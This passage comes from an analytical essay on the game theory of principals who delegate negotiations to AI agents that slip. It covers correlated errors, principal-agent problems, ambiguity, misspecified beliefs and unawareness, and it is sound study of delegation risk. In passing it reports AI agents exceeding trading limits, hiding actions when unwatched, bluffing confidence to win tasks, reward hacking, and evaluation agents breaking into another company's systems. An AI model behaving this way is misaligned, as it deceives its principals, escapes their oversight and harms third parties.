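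The revised plans depend continuously on the old ones, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that the rule leaves some combination of plans unchanged. In that combination, no option does better than the plan it belongs to. If one did, the rule would change the plan by giving that option more weight and the least profitable option in use less. So nobody can gain by changing plans, and the plans are in equilibrium. In the example, the rule leaves the plans unchanged when each principal says "hard" with probability 17/24, or about 71%. After slips, each agent is then hard exactly 2/3 of the time, as in the original mixed equilibrium.

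The requirement of a finite list is weaker than it sounds, because there are only finitely many prompts below any given length, though far too many to put in a table. A continuous range of options needs extra conditions. Without them an equilibrium may not exist, as with the pricing firms that could raise their algorithms' learning speed without limit. Even for a finite game, the theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists. There may be several, and the principals may not find any of them.

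### How slips change the best instruction

Let *y* be the probability that the rival's agent is hard. By the earlier payoff formulas, a hard agent is then worth 2 − 3*y* more than a soft one. Since the instruction matters in only a fraction 1 − 2*e* of cases, the gain from saying "hard" instead of "soft" is

(1 − 2*e*)(2 − 3*y*)

Suppose both agents slip independently and at the same rate. Ada's expected payoffs are then as follows, and Ben's are the same with the roles swapped.

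| Ada says / Ben says | No slips | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard / hard | 0 | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| hard / soft | 5 | 4.33 | 2.68 |
| soft / hard | 1 | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| soft / soft | 3 | 2.97 | 2.52 |

At a slip rate of 0.1, the two equilibria with opposite instructions survive. Ada's expected payoff is still higher if she says "soft" when Ben says "hard" (1.13 against 0.57) and "hard" when Ben says "soft" (4.33 against 2.97).

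At 0.4, "hard" is better whatever Ben says, because it yields 1.92 rather than 1.88 if Ben says "hard", and 2.68 rather than 2.52 if Ben says "soft". "Hard" is now the dominant choice for both principals, so each gets 1.92, although each would get 2.52 if both said "soft". The game has changed from Chicken to a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the outcomes are worth the same as before.

The change comes at a slip rate of 1/3. Being soft is the better choice only against a rival who is hard more than 2/3 of the time, and an agent that slips more than 1/3 of the time is never that hard, even when its principal wants it to be. The threat is then too weak to make Ada back down. At a slip rate of exactly 1/2 the instructions have no effect, and above 1/2 a principal should tell the agent to do the opposite of what they want.

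The combined payoff drops abruptly at the same point. Just below one third, an equilibrium in which the two principals give opposite instructions yields them 4.67 in total. Just above it, the only equilibrium yields 3.33. The extra slips do little harm themselves, but they change what the principals ask for, so a tiny deterioration in the agents can cause a large loss.

The formula also shows that Ada's best instruction depends on how often Ben's agent slips. Her own agent's slip rate affects the size of her gain but not which instruction is better, as long as it stays below 1/2. Suppose Ada's agent never slips and Ben's slips 40% of the time. Ben's agent can't be hard more than 60% of the time, so Ada's best instruction is "hard" whatever Ben chooses, and Ben's best response is "soft". Ada gets 3 and Ben gets 0.6. If both agents were reliable, there would also be an equilibrium that favours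 Ben, but his agent's slips rule it out.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten supposed that players might pick an action they didn't intend, as if their hand had trembled. He used this to rule out equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. But he let the probability of a tremble shrink towards zero, and an AI agent's error rate may be well above zero.

Measured rates of misconduct vary widely. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) includes a test of how often agents exceeded a position limit, a cap on how much of something a trader may hold. In one of three settings, GPT-5.4 broke the limit in 2% of the runs in which it acted, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini broke it in 92%. In the other two settings, GPT-5.4-mini never broke it. Exceeding a limit isn't the same as doing the opposite of an instruction, so these are not slip rates for the negotiation. They do suggest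 that both 0.1 and 0.4 are within the range a principal might face, and that the odds depend on the setting as well as the model.

The behaviour of the negotiating agents that Zhu and colleagues tested also depended on the brief. Buyer agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. The theory can handle this if the principals know the odds for each brief, because each brief then gets its own row in the table. Using a single slip rate for every instruction is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short.

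### When both agents slip together

So far the agents have slipped independently. If they run on the same model, they may slip in the same negotiations. In the extreme case, with a slip rate of 0.4, both agents do as they are told 60% of the time and both do the opposite 40% of the time:

| | Ben says "soft" | Ben says "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada says "soft"** | 1.8, 1.8 | 2.6, 3.4 |
| **Ada says "hard"** | 3.4, 2.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

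The game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it again has the two equilibria in which Ada and Ben give opposite instructions. If their instructions are opposite, a shared slip only swaps which agent is hard, so the deal never collapses. If their instructions are the same, their agents always do the same thing, so a slip by one agent alone can no longer save the deal.

A very small correlation between the agents' slips is enough to stop "hard" from being dominant. Against a hard instruction, "hard" beats "soft" by only 0.04 when slips are independent and loses by 1.4 when they are fully shared. If the agents share their slips in a fraction *c* of negotiations and slip independently in the rest, "hard" stops being dominant once *c* exceeds 1/36, or about 2.8%. Whatever the slip rate, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma once the correlation exceeds 2.9%.

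The errors of real models are much more correlated than that, at least in forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model and 0.40 between those of agents on different models. Ten agents on one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. Using different providers may therefore give Ada and Ben less independence than they expect.

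I would not apply these figures directly to the negotiation. Some forecasting questions are harder than others, and two forecasters can miss the same hard question without sharing a quirk. Two copies of a model also draw their words separately, so the randomness in each reply isn't shared. They do share a tendency to react the same way to the same input, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes as a way for many agents to fail at once. Slips would be correlated if, for example, both agents misread the word "hard" in certain kinds of contract and the principals didn't know which kinds.

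A shared quirk might also push both agents towards the *same conduct*, whatever their instructions. Suppose that in 40% of negotiations both agents are hard, in another 40% both are soft, and in the remaining 20% each follows its instruction. Each agent still has a slip rate of 0.4. In the equilibria, the principals again give opposite instructions, but they now get only 2.2 and 1.4, compared with 3.4 and 2.6 when the slips swap the agents' roles. The principals therefore need to know what the agents do when they slip together, as well as how often it happens.

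A shared source of randomness can be useful if somebody designs it. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two principals who want their agents to use the same communication format but disagree about which. If the principals randomise separately in equilibrium, each expects a payoff of about 0.92. If a mediator tosses one coin and recommends the same format to both, each expects 4, and neither gains by ignoring the advice. In Ada and Ben's negotiation, a mediator could toss a coin to decide whose agent will be hard, which would give each of them 3 on average. They can't expect their agents to arrange this unaided. Players in Chicken do better when they choose different actions, and *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models were much better than people at choosing the same action as each other but much worse at choosing different ones.

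### A prediction about instructions, not conduct

Even when the odds are known and the equilibrium is unique, the theory now predicts less than it did. At a slip rate of 0.4 with independent slips, it predicts that Ada and Ben will both instruct their agents to be hard. It gives only probabilities for the negotiation itself, with a 36% chance that both agents are hard, a 48% chance that exactly one is, and a 16% chance that both are soft.

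This makes the theory difficult to test by watching agents. If both principals had said "soft", exactly one agent would still have been hard 48% of the time, and the figures for both hard and neither hard would have been swapped. Telling two hard instructions from two soft ones with a 5% risk of error would take about 33 negotiations. Telling slips from deliberate mixing is even harder. If perfectly obedient agents played the original mixed equilibrium, both would be hard 44% of the time, one 44% and neither 11%, which is not far from the 36%, 48% and 16% that slips produce. Reading the briefs is a much easier test, because they always say "hard" if the agents are slipping and vary if the principals are mixing.

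Ada only needs the averages to choose an instruction, but a regulator or supplier who cares whether deals collapse has to look at how the agents behave. 36% of their negotiations end in a failure that neither principal wanted.

### When the agent has to count as a player

All of this assumes that the agents have no aims that affect the odds. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that this is often wrong. In economics, a *principal-agent problem* arises when someone (the principal) delegates a task to an agent who wants something different and knows things the principal doesn't. The paper applies this idea both to people who delegate to language models and to models that delegate to other models.

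Rauba and colleagues distinguish two sources of trouble. With *hidden information*, the agent knows something about itself before the principal takes it on, as the seller of a used car knows whether the car is bad. With *hidden action*, the principal can't see what the agent does afterwards. In their example of hidden action, an employer sees how much gold a miner finds but not how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a rich find from 1/3 to 2/3. On a fixed wage, the miner doesn't work hard, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

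Rauba and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents because an agent will often know things that its principal doesn't. It receives documents, tool results and messages that the principal never looks at, and checking everything could take longer than doing the task. They also cite experiments in which models deceived people or withheld information when their goals conflicted with their instructions. They conclude that an agent with conflicting goals, private information and some awareness of being watched will rationally hide what it is doing.

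They also consider the objection that language models aren't rational enough for such a theory. They reply that economists use rationality as a simplification even for people, and that the simplification suits AI agents better because developers train them to optimise an objective. I don't find this fully convincing, since Foster's models had plenty of training and still played matching pennies badly.

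Private information alone doesn't make an agent a player either. If Ada's agent sees a document she hasn't read and reacts to it in a fixed way, she can average over what the document might contain. She can also account for an agent that behaves better under supervision, as long as the effect is known. Suppose monitoring cuts her agent's slip rate from 0.4 to 0.1, and Ben's agent has a slip rate of 0.1. "Hard and monitored" then becomes another option in the table. Monitoring is worth 0.51 to Ada if she says "hard" and Ben says "soft", and 0.21 if she says "soft" and Ben says "hard". She can compare those figures with the cost of monitoring.

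The difficulty begins when the agent reacts to what it *expects* Ada to do. If it slips more often when it thinks she probably isn't watching, its slip rate depends on how often she watches, and how often she should watch depends on its slip rate. Nobody can know the odds before solving the game, so the model has to include the agent as a player.

Experiments can partly answer whether current models respond to rewards at all. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let each agent either take a small reward for itself or pay a fee to learn which option would harm its partner. In one version, a script played the partner, and the team always succeeded if the agent paid the fee. Malenfant varied the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward. Paying was worthwhile for the agent only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee.

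GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always paid when it was 0.05 above. Nemotron-3 Ultra went from paying in 0 of 405 decisions to paying in 404 of 405. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put its partner's safety first. In this version, a principal could treat Fable as an agent that nearly always pays. But when both partners were live models, Fable stopped paying altogether as the fee rose, so it doesn't ignore the fee in every setting.

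Sol's "rewards" were numbers in a prompt, so it may not be a self-interested player even though it looks like one. If Ada writes those numbers, an agent that maximises them is obeying her, and she can treat them as part of her instruction. The agent becomes a separate player if its aims come from somewhere else, as Fable's concern for its partner apparently did, and if how it pursues them depends on what it expects others to do.

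*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which counts an incentive as real only if the principal can set it, it depends on verified results, and it enters the agent's decision. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, adding talk of incentives to the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources on the hardest group of tasks raised its success rate from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This didn't require the agent to have preferences. Ada could get the same effect by buying a better lottery, but on these figures it would be worth the money only if a failure cost her a good deal, since the cost per success also rose. Su's result doesn't contradict Malenfant's, because a stated reward can change which action a model picks without making it better at a task it was already attempting.

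In at least one setting, the theory has to treat the agent as a player. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that knows how likely it is to succeed, reports its confidence, and earns a fee whenever the user gives it the task. The user would like to delegate only the tasks that will probably succeed. The paper proves that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in its two-period game. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could claim confidence every time without harming its reputation. How often the agent bluffs depends on how much the user trusts it, which should in turn depend on how often it bluffs.

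A language model in the agent's role claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Where full bluffing was best, it still bluffed less than the equilibrium predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. Arghal and colleagues calculated the user's loss from the bluffing by treating the agent as a lottery again, with odds taken from its measured reporting habits. The user loses 68% of the possible gains from delegating, and even a user who understood the habits perfectly could recover less than a third of that loss.

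## When the odds are unknown, mistaken or not imagined

So far Ada and Ben have known how often each agent slips. Real principals rarely know this, but the argument for treating them as the players requires them to know the odds or to choose as if they did. Ada may have only a best guess about the slip rate, or she may think that no single guess is justified. She may also be wrong about how her agent works, or the agent may do something she never imagined. Game theorists have a reply in each case, but the theory's predictions then depend on further facts about Ada that an analyst would have to find out.

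### A best guess about the agents

The usual reply is that Ada doesn't need the true odds. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions on a person's choices. Someone who meets them acts as if they had a probability for every possible state of the world and a utility for every consequence. These probabilities are *subjective*, meaning they express what the person believes. A *prior* is the set of probabilities somebody holds before seeing further evidence. If Ada meets Savage's conditions, she has a prior about the slip rate of Ben's agent, as she does about any other unknown.

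Suppose she thinks this rate is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. If her doubts about Ben's agent are unrelated to her doubts about her own, only the average, 0.25, matters for her choice. She expects Ben's agent to be hard 75% of the time if he says "hard". That is more than 2/3, so her best reply is "soft", and the game is still Chicken. If she instead gives 0.4 a probability of about 87%, the average is 0.36. She now expects Ben's agent to be hard at most 64% of the time, so "hard" is her best instruction whatever he says. If Ben thinks the same about her agent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

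The agents are the same in both cases, and only the beliefs differ. A single observation can move Ada from one game to the other. If she starts from even odds and sees Ben's agent slip once, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities) raises the average to 0.34, and "hard" becomes dominant for her. If the agent obeys the next time, the average falls to 0.32 and "hard" stops being dominant.

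Knowing the average slip rate isn't always enough, either. Suppose Ada and Ben use the same model, so their agents share an unknown slip rate but slip independently. If the rate is 0.4, "hard" beats "soft" by only 0.04 against a hard instruction, because instructions have little effect on such unreliable agents. If the rate is 0.1, "hard" loses by 0.56. Ada should therefore say "hard" only if she thinks a rate of 0.4 is at least 14 times as likely as 0.1. When the average is 0.36, a rate of 0.4 is only 6.5 times as likely, so her best reply is "soft" after all.

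Ada also has to think about what Ben believes. John Harsanyi's method, from the 1960s, treats each player as one of several possible *types*, each with its own information and beliefs. Chance draws the types, the players know the odds of the draw, and each type chooses its best option. Suppose Ada's average for Ben's agent is 0.25, but Ben may be a type who distrusts her agent and always says "hard". She should say "soft" only if she thinks he will say "hard" with a probability above 5/6, so her choice depends on what she thinks he believes about her agent.

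*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) cites this sensitivity to beliefs as a reason to look for kinds of equilibrium that don't require beliefs. If an analyst can give Ada any prior, the theory can explain both "hard" and "soft" as replies to a hard instruction. It still rules out two soft instructions as an equilibrium as long as everybody thinks the slip rates are below 1/2, because "hard" is then the best reply to "soft". A more specific prediction requires evidence about what Ada believes.

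### Deciding whether to delegate at all

Ada may also be uncertain about her agent's beliefs, its values and its *reach*, meaning the options open to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. The principal has a prior over all three and delegates if she expects to do better that way.

Their results depend heavily on how much she delegates. To be willing to hand over *any* decision to an agent that shares her values, she must trust its judgement completely, meaning that if she learns the agent expects a quantity to be at least some number, she must come to expect the same. If the agent's values may differ from hers, she must also come to agree with its preferences once she learns its beliefs and values. Hardly any principal could defer to a current AI agent in this way.

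Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average. The agent can first rule out one of the two wrong values, but it misvalues the contents. Half the time it adds 4 to every amount, and half the time it subtracts 3. If it adds 4, it always opens the box, so the principal still averages 2. If it subtracts 3, it opens the box only when it has ruled out −5, and she averages 1.83. Delegating would average her 1.92 overall, so she should decide for herself.

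The example also shows that a fairly small chance of alignment may be enough to justify delegating. An agent with the same information and no distortion would average 2.33. If the principal knows she will get either this agent or the distorted one, she does better by delegating when she thinks the chance of getting the undistorted one is above 20%. This extension is mine, but it fits Herrmann and colleagues' conclusion that delegating a particular kind of task can be rational even when misalignment is quite likely.

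Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the agent maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They say the assumption rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with the context. They defend it partly as a standard for good decisions. They also argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify with rational and transparent agents, it can only be harder to justify with opaque ones.

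The argument about Ada and Ben depends less on the assumption about the agent than on the one about the principal. Ada needs probabilities for what her agent will do, and she can have those even if its preferences are inconsistent. But if Ada isn't Bayesian, the case for analysing her choice this way loses one of its premises. The model also has only one principal, so it covers when to delegate but not what happens when a rival is making the same decision.

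### When no single guess seems justified

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that doesn't fit any prior. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If they prefer it when red wins, that implies they think red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn. Preferring it when black wins implies they think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

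Uncertainty is called *ambiguity* when a person can't settle on one set of probabilities or doesn't trust any single estimate. This seems to describe Ada's position well if she has only a sales brochure and a few conflicting test reports. *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in extensive games* argues that a rational player faces genuine uncertainty once an opponent has departed from rational play. Ada may be in much the same position with agents that never played rationally, though she can collect statistics on them.

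The best-known reply comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Their decision maker has a set *C* of possible priors instead of one, and values an option *f* by its worst expected utility:

*J*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of the expected utility of *f* under *P*

This is the *maxmin* rule, because the person picks the option whose minimum is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people choose this way exactly when their preferences meet a list of conditions. Most are conventional, but two differ from those behind ordinary expected utility. First, independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is preferred, has to hold only when the third option gives the same prospects in every state. Second, a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's example, tossing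 a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the second urn, so someone who dislikes ambiguity may well prefer the coin.

Suppose Ada and Ben know only that each agent's slip rate is between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the worst expected payoff for each principal, with Ada's first.

| | Ben says "soft" | Ben says "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada says "soft"** | 2.28, 2.28 | 0.92, 2.68 |
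| **Ada says "hard"** | 2.68, 0.92 | 0.57, 0.57 |

The best reply to "hard" is "soft" (0.92 against 0.57), and the best reply to "soft" is "hard" (2.68 against 2.28). So the game is Chicken again, with an equilibrium at each pair of opposite instructions. *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022) also uses a Nash equilibrium of the game with worst-case expected payoffs. It studies how two business partners can separate when one names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell.

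The worst case is different in each cell. If both principals say "hard", Ada's worst case is that both agents are reliable, because reliable hard agents wreck the deal. If she says "soft" and Ben says "hard", her worst case is that his agent is reliable and hers isn't. If Ben says "soft", her worst case is that his agent slips as often as possible. A maxmin principal therefore has no single estimate of either agent's reliability. Many people would find this an odd way to make decisions.

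The rule needs little information in this example. If all the possible slip rates are below 1/2 and the lowest is below 1/3, the game is Chicken. Ada doesn't have to know whether 0.25 or 0.36 is the better estimate, though that difference was decisive when she had a single prior. She backs down if she can't rule out that Ben's agent is fairly reliable.

But this result relies on pessimism. An optimist with the same information would compare the best cases. If the other player says "hard", saying "hard" is then worth 1.98 and saying "soft" 1.88. If the other player says "soft", the figures are 4.33 and 3.48. "Hard" is therefore dominant for an optimist, so two optimists are in effect playing a different game from two pessimists with the same agents and evidence.

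*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for a choice, only one of which depends on the chooser's attitude to unknown odds. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Against a rival who says "soft", saying "hard" is objectively rational because it is better at every slip rate in the range. Against a rival who says "hard", neither instruction is objectively rational, because the better one depends on whether his agent slips more than 1/3 of the time. If the theory relies only on objective rationality, it can rule out both players saying "soft" but can't choose among the other three combinations.

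An *ex-post equilibrium* is stricter still. It has to be a Nash equilibrium whatever the true values are, so nobody would regret their choice after learning them. If both slip rates could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, each pair of opposite instructions is an ex-post equilibrium. If they could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, there is none, even with randomised instructions. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* calls the concept very conservative and notes that whether such an equilibrium exists depends on the game and on what the players are uncertain about.

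Ada may regard Ben's instruction as ambiguous, as well as his agent's slip rate. If she has no idea what he will say, her worst case is 0.57 for "hard" and 0.92 for "soft", so she says "soft". If Ben reasons the same way, both say "soft", which isn't an equilibrium of the table above, since either could gain by switching. If the true slip rate is 0.4, each gets 2.52, which is more than the 1.92 each would get if they knew the rate, because they would then both say "hard".

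Dow and Werlang (1993), in *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, extend Nash equilibrium to two-player games with ambiguity of this kind. They prove that an equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty. They also show that cautious maxmin play can be an equilibrium outcome even where it isn't rationalizable, which roughly means that no reasonable belief about the other player would justify it.

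When two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly twice, standard theory predicts that both will defect in the second round, so neither has anything to gain by cooperating in the first. Dow and Werlang show that this backward reasoning can fail under ambiguity. A principal whose agent meets the same rival twice may therefore have reasons for restraint that the standard analysis omits.

Nash equilibrium assumes players of the kind Savage described. *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players* points out that theorists who allow for ambiguity aversion therefore have to redefine it, and several have done so in different ways. An analyst would have to pick one of these definitions, and would also need to know the range of slip rates each principal considers plausible and how cautious each principal is.

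### When the principal's view of the agent is wrong

More evidence usually helps someone with a poor prior, but it may not help someone with a *misspecified model*, where the truth isn't among the possibilities they consider. Ada would have such a model if she were sure that her agent slips between 0 and 15% of the time, when it actually slips 40% of the time.

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) work out what happens when people like this keep playing and learning. They describe each situation both as it is and as each player thinks it might be. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best option given their beliefs, and of the beliefs they consider possible, they hold the ones that best fit what they observe. In a Nash equilibrium, each player also chooses the best option given their beliefs, but those beliefs must be correct.

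A standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defines the best fit. If Ada's agent really slips 40% of the time, the divergence of a believed slip rate *e* is

*K*(*e*) = 0.4 ln(0.4/*e*) + 0.6 ln(0.6/(1 − *e*))

This divergence is zero when *e* is 0.4 and grows as *e* moves away from 0.4, reaching 0.18 at *e* = 0.15 and 0.56 at *e* = 0.05. Esponda and Pouzo explain why it is the right measure for someone who uses Bayes' rule. After *t* observations, the ratio between the probabilities of two candidate beliefs is roughly exp(*td*), where *d* is the difference between their divergences. If Ada initially thought 0.05 and 0.15 equally likely, then after 20 negotiations she would typically think 0.15 about 1,700 times as likely. Her belief settles at 0.15, the closest it can get to the true value of 0.4.

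This mistake may do no harm, because her own agent's slip rate doesn't change which instruction is better as long as that rate is below 1/2. If Ben's agent is hard 40% of the time, "hard" is her better instruction whether her own agent never slips, slips 15% of the time or slips 40% of the time. She will be disappointed by her average payoff, but no other instruction would have improved it.

The mistake hurts Ada when the "hard" instruction costs extra. Suppose a hard agent needs a more expensive model, which adds 0.5 to the cost. If Ada believed that her agent never slipped, she would expect "hard" to gain her 0.8 before the added cost and 0.3 after it. With a true slip rate of 0.4, the gain before the added cost is only 0.16, so she loses 0.34 each time. The expensive model is worth paying for only if its slip rate is below about 19%.

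Esponda and Pouzo's main theorem does not cover a belief in *exactly* zero slips, because Ada would consider the first slip impossible. An analyst can still study that belief by assuming that she never revises it. The theorem does apply if she allows for any slip rate up to 15%. Her belief then settles at 0.15, she expects "hard" to gain her 0.56 at a cost of 0.5, and she keeps losing 0.34.

Ada's mistake can hurt Ben more than it hurts her. Suppose that his agent also slips 40% of the time, that saying "hard" also lowers his payoff by 0.5, and that he knows all this. If Ada knew it too, each would say "soft" and get 2.52. Because she is wrong, she says "hard", while Ben still does best by saying "soft". Her payoff falls by 0.34 to 2.18, and his falls by 0.64 to 1.88, although he has made no mistake.

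I doubt that many principals would stay wrong in this way. After 100 negotiations with 40 slips, Ada would have seen a result that had about a one in a billion chance under her own theory. Most people would start to doubt the theory. Esponda and Pouzo's players never do, because they only choose among the possibilities they started with.

A mistake is easier to believe when it fits the overall figures. Suppose Ada's agent slips 10% of the time in routine contracts and 40% of the time in unusual ones, and she handles equal numbers of each. If she assumes a single slip rate, her records will match a rate of 25%. At that rate "hard" would gain her 0.4 for a cost of 0.5, so she never uses it. In routine contracts it would gain her 0.64 for the same cost, so she gives up 0.14 in each one. She would discover this only if she thought to sort her records by type of contract.

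In Esponda and Pouzo's own example of this kind, a worker doesn't realise that the tax rate rises with income. In one version, the worker thinks that the tax on an extra dollar equals the average rate paid so far, and works too hard. In another, the worker fits a straight line to past tax bills. The line has the wrong shape but the right slope at the worker's own income, so the worker chooses the right amount of effort. With an invented tax of *z*²/4 on income *z* and a cost of *x*²/4 for effort *x*, the best effort is 1. The first worker chooses 4/3 and ends up 0.06 worse off, while the second loses nothing.

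In another of their examples, an instructor criticises students after poor performances and praises them after good ones. The comments have no effect, and each performance is independent of the last. A poor performance is still usually followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one, so the instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In their model the instructor also incurs a penalty for undeserved comments. If that penalty is twice the size of the performance, their equation implies that the instructor ends up criticising about 81% of performances, when the right figure is half. A principal who rewrites an agent's brief after every bad negotiation would see the same apparent improvement, even if the new wording did nothing.

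Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk–Nash equilibrium exists in finite games, under fairly mild conditions on what the players consider possible, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, which it may not, it settles at such an equilibrium. The players assume that their environment isn't changing, which is doubtful when developers keep replacing the models.

Here an analyst also needs to know the principal's theory of the agent. This is demanding, but it constrains the model somewhat, because the principal's beliefs must follow from that theory and the evidence. If Ada assumes a single slip rate, the model predicts both that she will believe 25% and how that belief would change if she took on more unusual contracts. An analyst who assigned her a belief of 25% directly would not predict the change.

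Without the condition on what players consider possible, there may be no equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo give an example of someone who chooses between two actions, A and B, and considers only two theories. In one, A never succeeds, though in reality it succeeds a quarter of the time. Whenever the person uses A, its occasional successes rule out that theory, and the other theory makes B look better. If the person uses only B, the theory that A never succeeds fits best and makes A look better. No choice is stable, so there is no equilibrium.

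### Conduct that nobody thought of

A principal is *unaware* of a possibility if it has never occurred to them. This differs from thinking it impossible, which requires having considered it. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts from the premise that Harsanyi's method can't represent unawareness, because his players can be unsure about almost anything but must know every move that anybody could make.

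Halpern and Rêgo illustrate the problem with a small game. Player A can stop, in which case both players get 1, or continue. If A continues, B chooses between an outcome where A gets 2 and B gets 3, and one where A gets nothing and B gets 2. A should continue, because B prefers the first outcome. But if A doesn't know that B can choose it, A expects to get nothing by continuing, and so stops. Both then get 1, and A never finds out that B had the other option.

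A can also stop despite being fully informed. Suppose A knows about the option but thinks there is a probability *p* that B is unaware of it. Continuing is then worth 2(1 − *p*) to A, so A stops if *p* is above 1/2.

Halpern and Rêgo solve this by writing down one game for the analyst and one for each view of the game that some player might hold. A *generalised Nash equilibrium* specifies what each player would do in each game they might take to be the real one, and each choice must be a best response within that game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Their proof treats the same person with two different views as two players, which turns the collection of games into one ordinary game.

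So game theorists can still find equilibria when players are unaware of some possibilities. But a player in a generalised equilibrium can be badly mistaken about what will happen, because equilibrium only requires responding well to the game the player has in mind. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have also developed models of unawareness, including one that uses rationalizability instead of equilibrium. This weaker requirement seems reasonable for people who may discover new moves halfway through a game they have never played.

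AI agents sometimes act in ways that no principal chose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI chose to run the evaluation, attacking another company was not one of the options it was considering.

A slip rate can't describe an event like this, because the agents didn't simply do the opposite of what somebody told them. Some of the harm also fell on a company that wouldn't have been listed as a player. But the incident doesn't show that nobody at OpenAI had thought of the possibility. People there may have considered it and thought it too unlikely to matter, which would be a mistaken prior rather than unawareness. Either way, principals who read about the incident can now take such conduct into account, which changes the game they think they are playing even if their agents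 haven't changed.

People can also know that they are overlooking something. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a *virtual move*, which stands for "something I haven't thought of" and has a payoff that reflects the player's impression of how things would go afterwards. They compare it to a chess program that searches a few moves ahead and then scores the position, because it can't follow every line to the end. Games with virtual moves always have a generalised equilibrium too.

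Suppose Ben says "soft" and both slip rates are 0.1, so that saying "hard" gains Ada 1.36. She thinks there is a 1% chance that a hard agent would do something drastic that she can't describe. She should still say "hard" if she would lose less than 136 from this unknown event, and "soft" if she would lose more. A loss of 136 would be disastrous in a negotiation where the largest payoff is 5, but an agent with access to her bank account could conceivably cause it. Ada can use the theory to choose once she has an estimate, but not to make the estimate, and by definition she has no examples of the event to base it on.

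### Briefs as incomplete contracts

Economists have dealt with a similar problem in contracts. A *complete* contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

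They argue that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, and covering even what they do think of takes effort. They also can't express some of what they want in a form that a learning system can use. In one of their examples, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program learned to circle collecting points without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise calls complete contracts infeasible for AI systems, because nobody can list all the possible outputs and say how good each would be.

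The comparison offers some support for treating principals as players. Economists still analyse people who sign incomplete contracts, because those people can plan for the gaps by agreeing to renegotiate when they know more or by leaving disputes to a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers can plan in similar ways, for instance by revising an objective after seeing what it leads to. Ada could tell her agent to check with her before doing anything unusual. She doesn't have to foresee what the unusual thing will be, and the instruction can be added to the deployment game as another option.

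It works only if the agent recognises what she would consider unusual, and here the comparison with contracts is weaker. A person who agrees to deliver peas knows without being told that rotten ones won't do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work because law and culture fill in the missing terms, and they propose research on building AI systems that can do the same. The better an agent fills gaps as a sensible employee would, the less it matters that its principal couldn't foresee them. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that even if AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and they think economists will need new methods to predict what such agents do.

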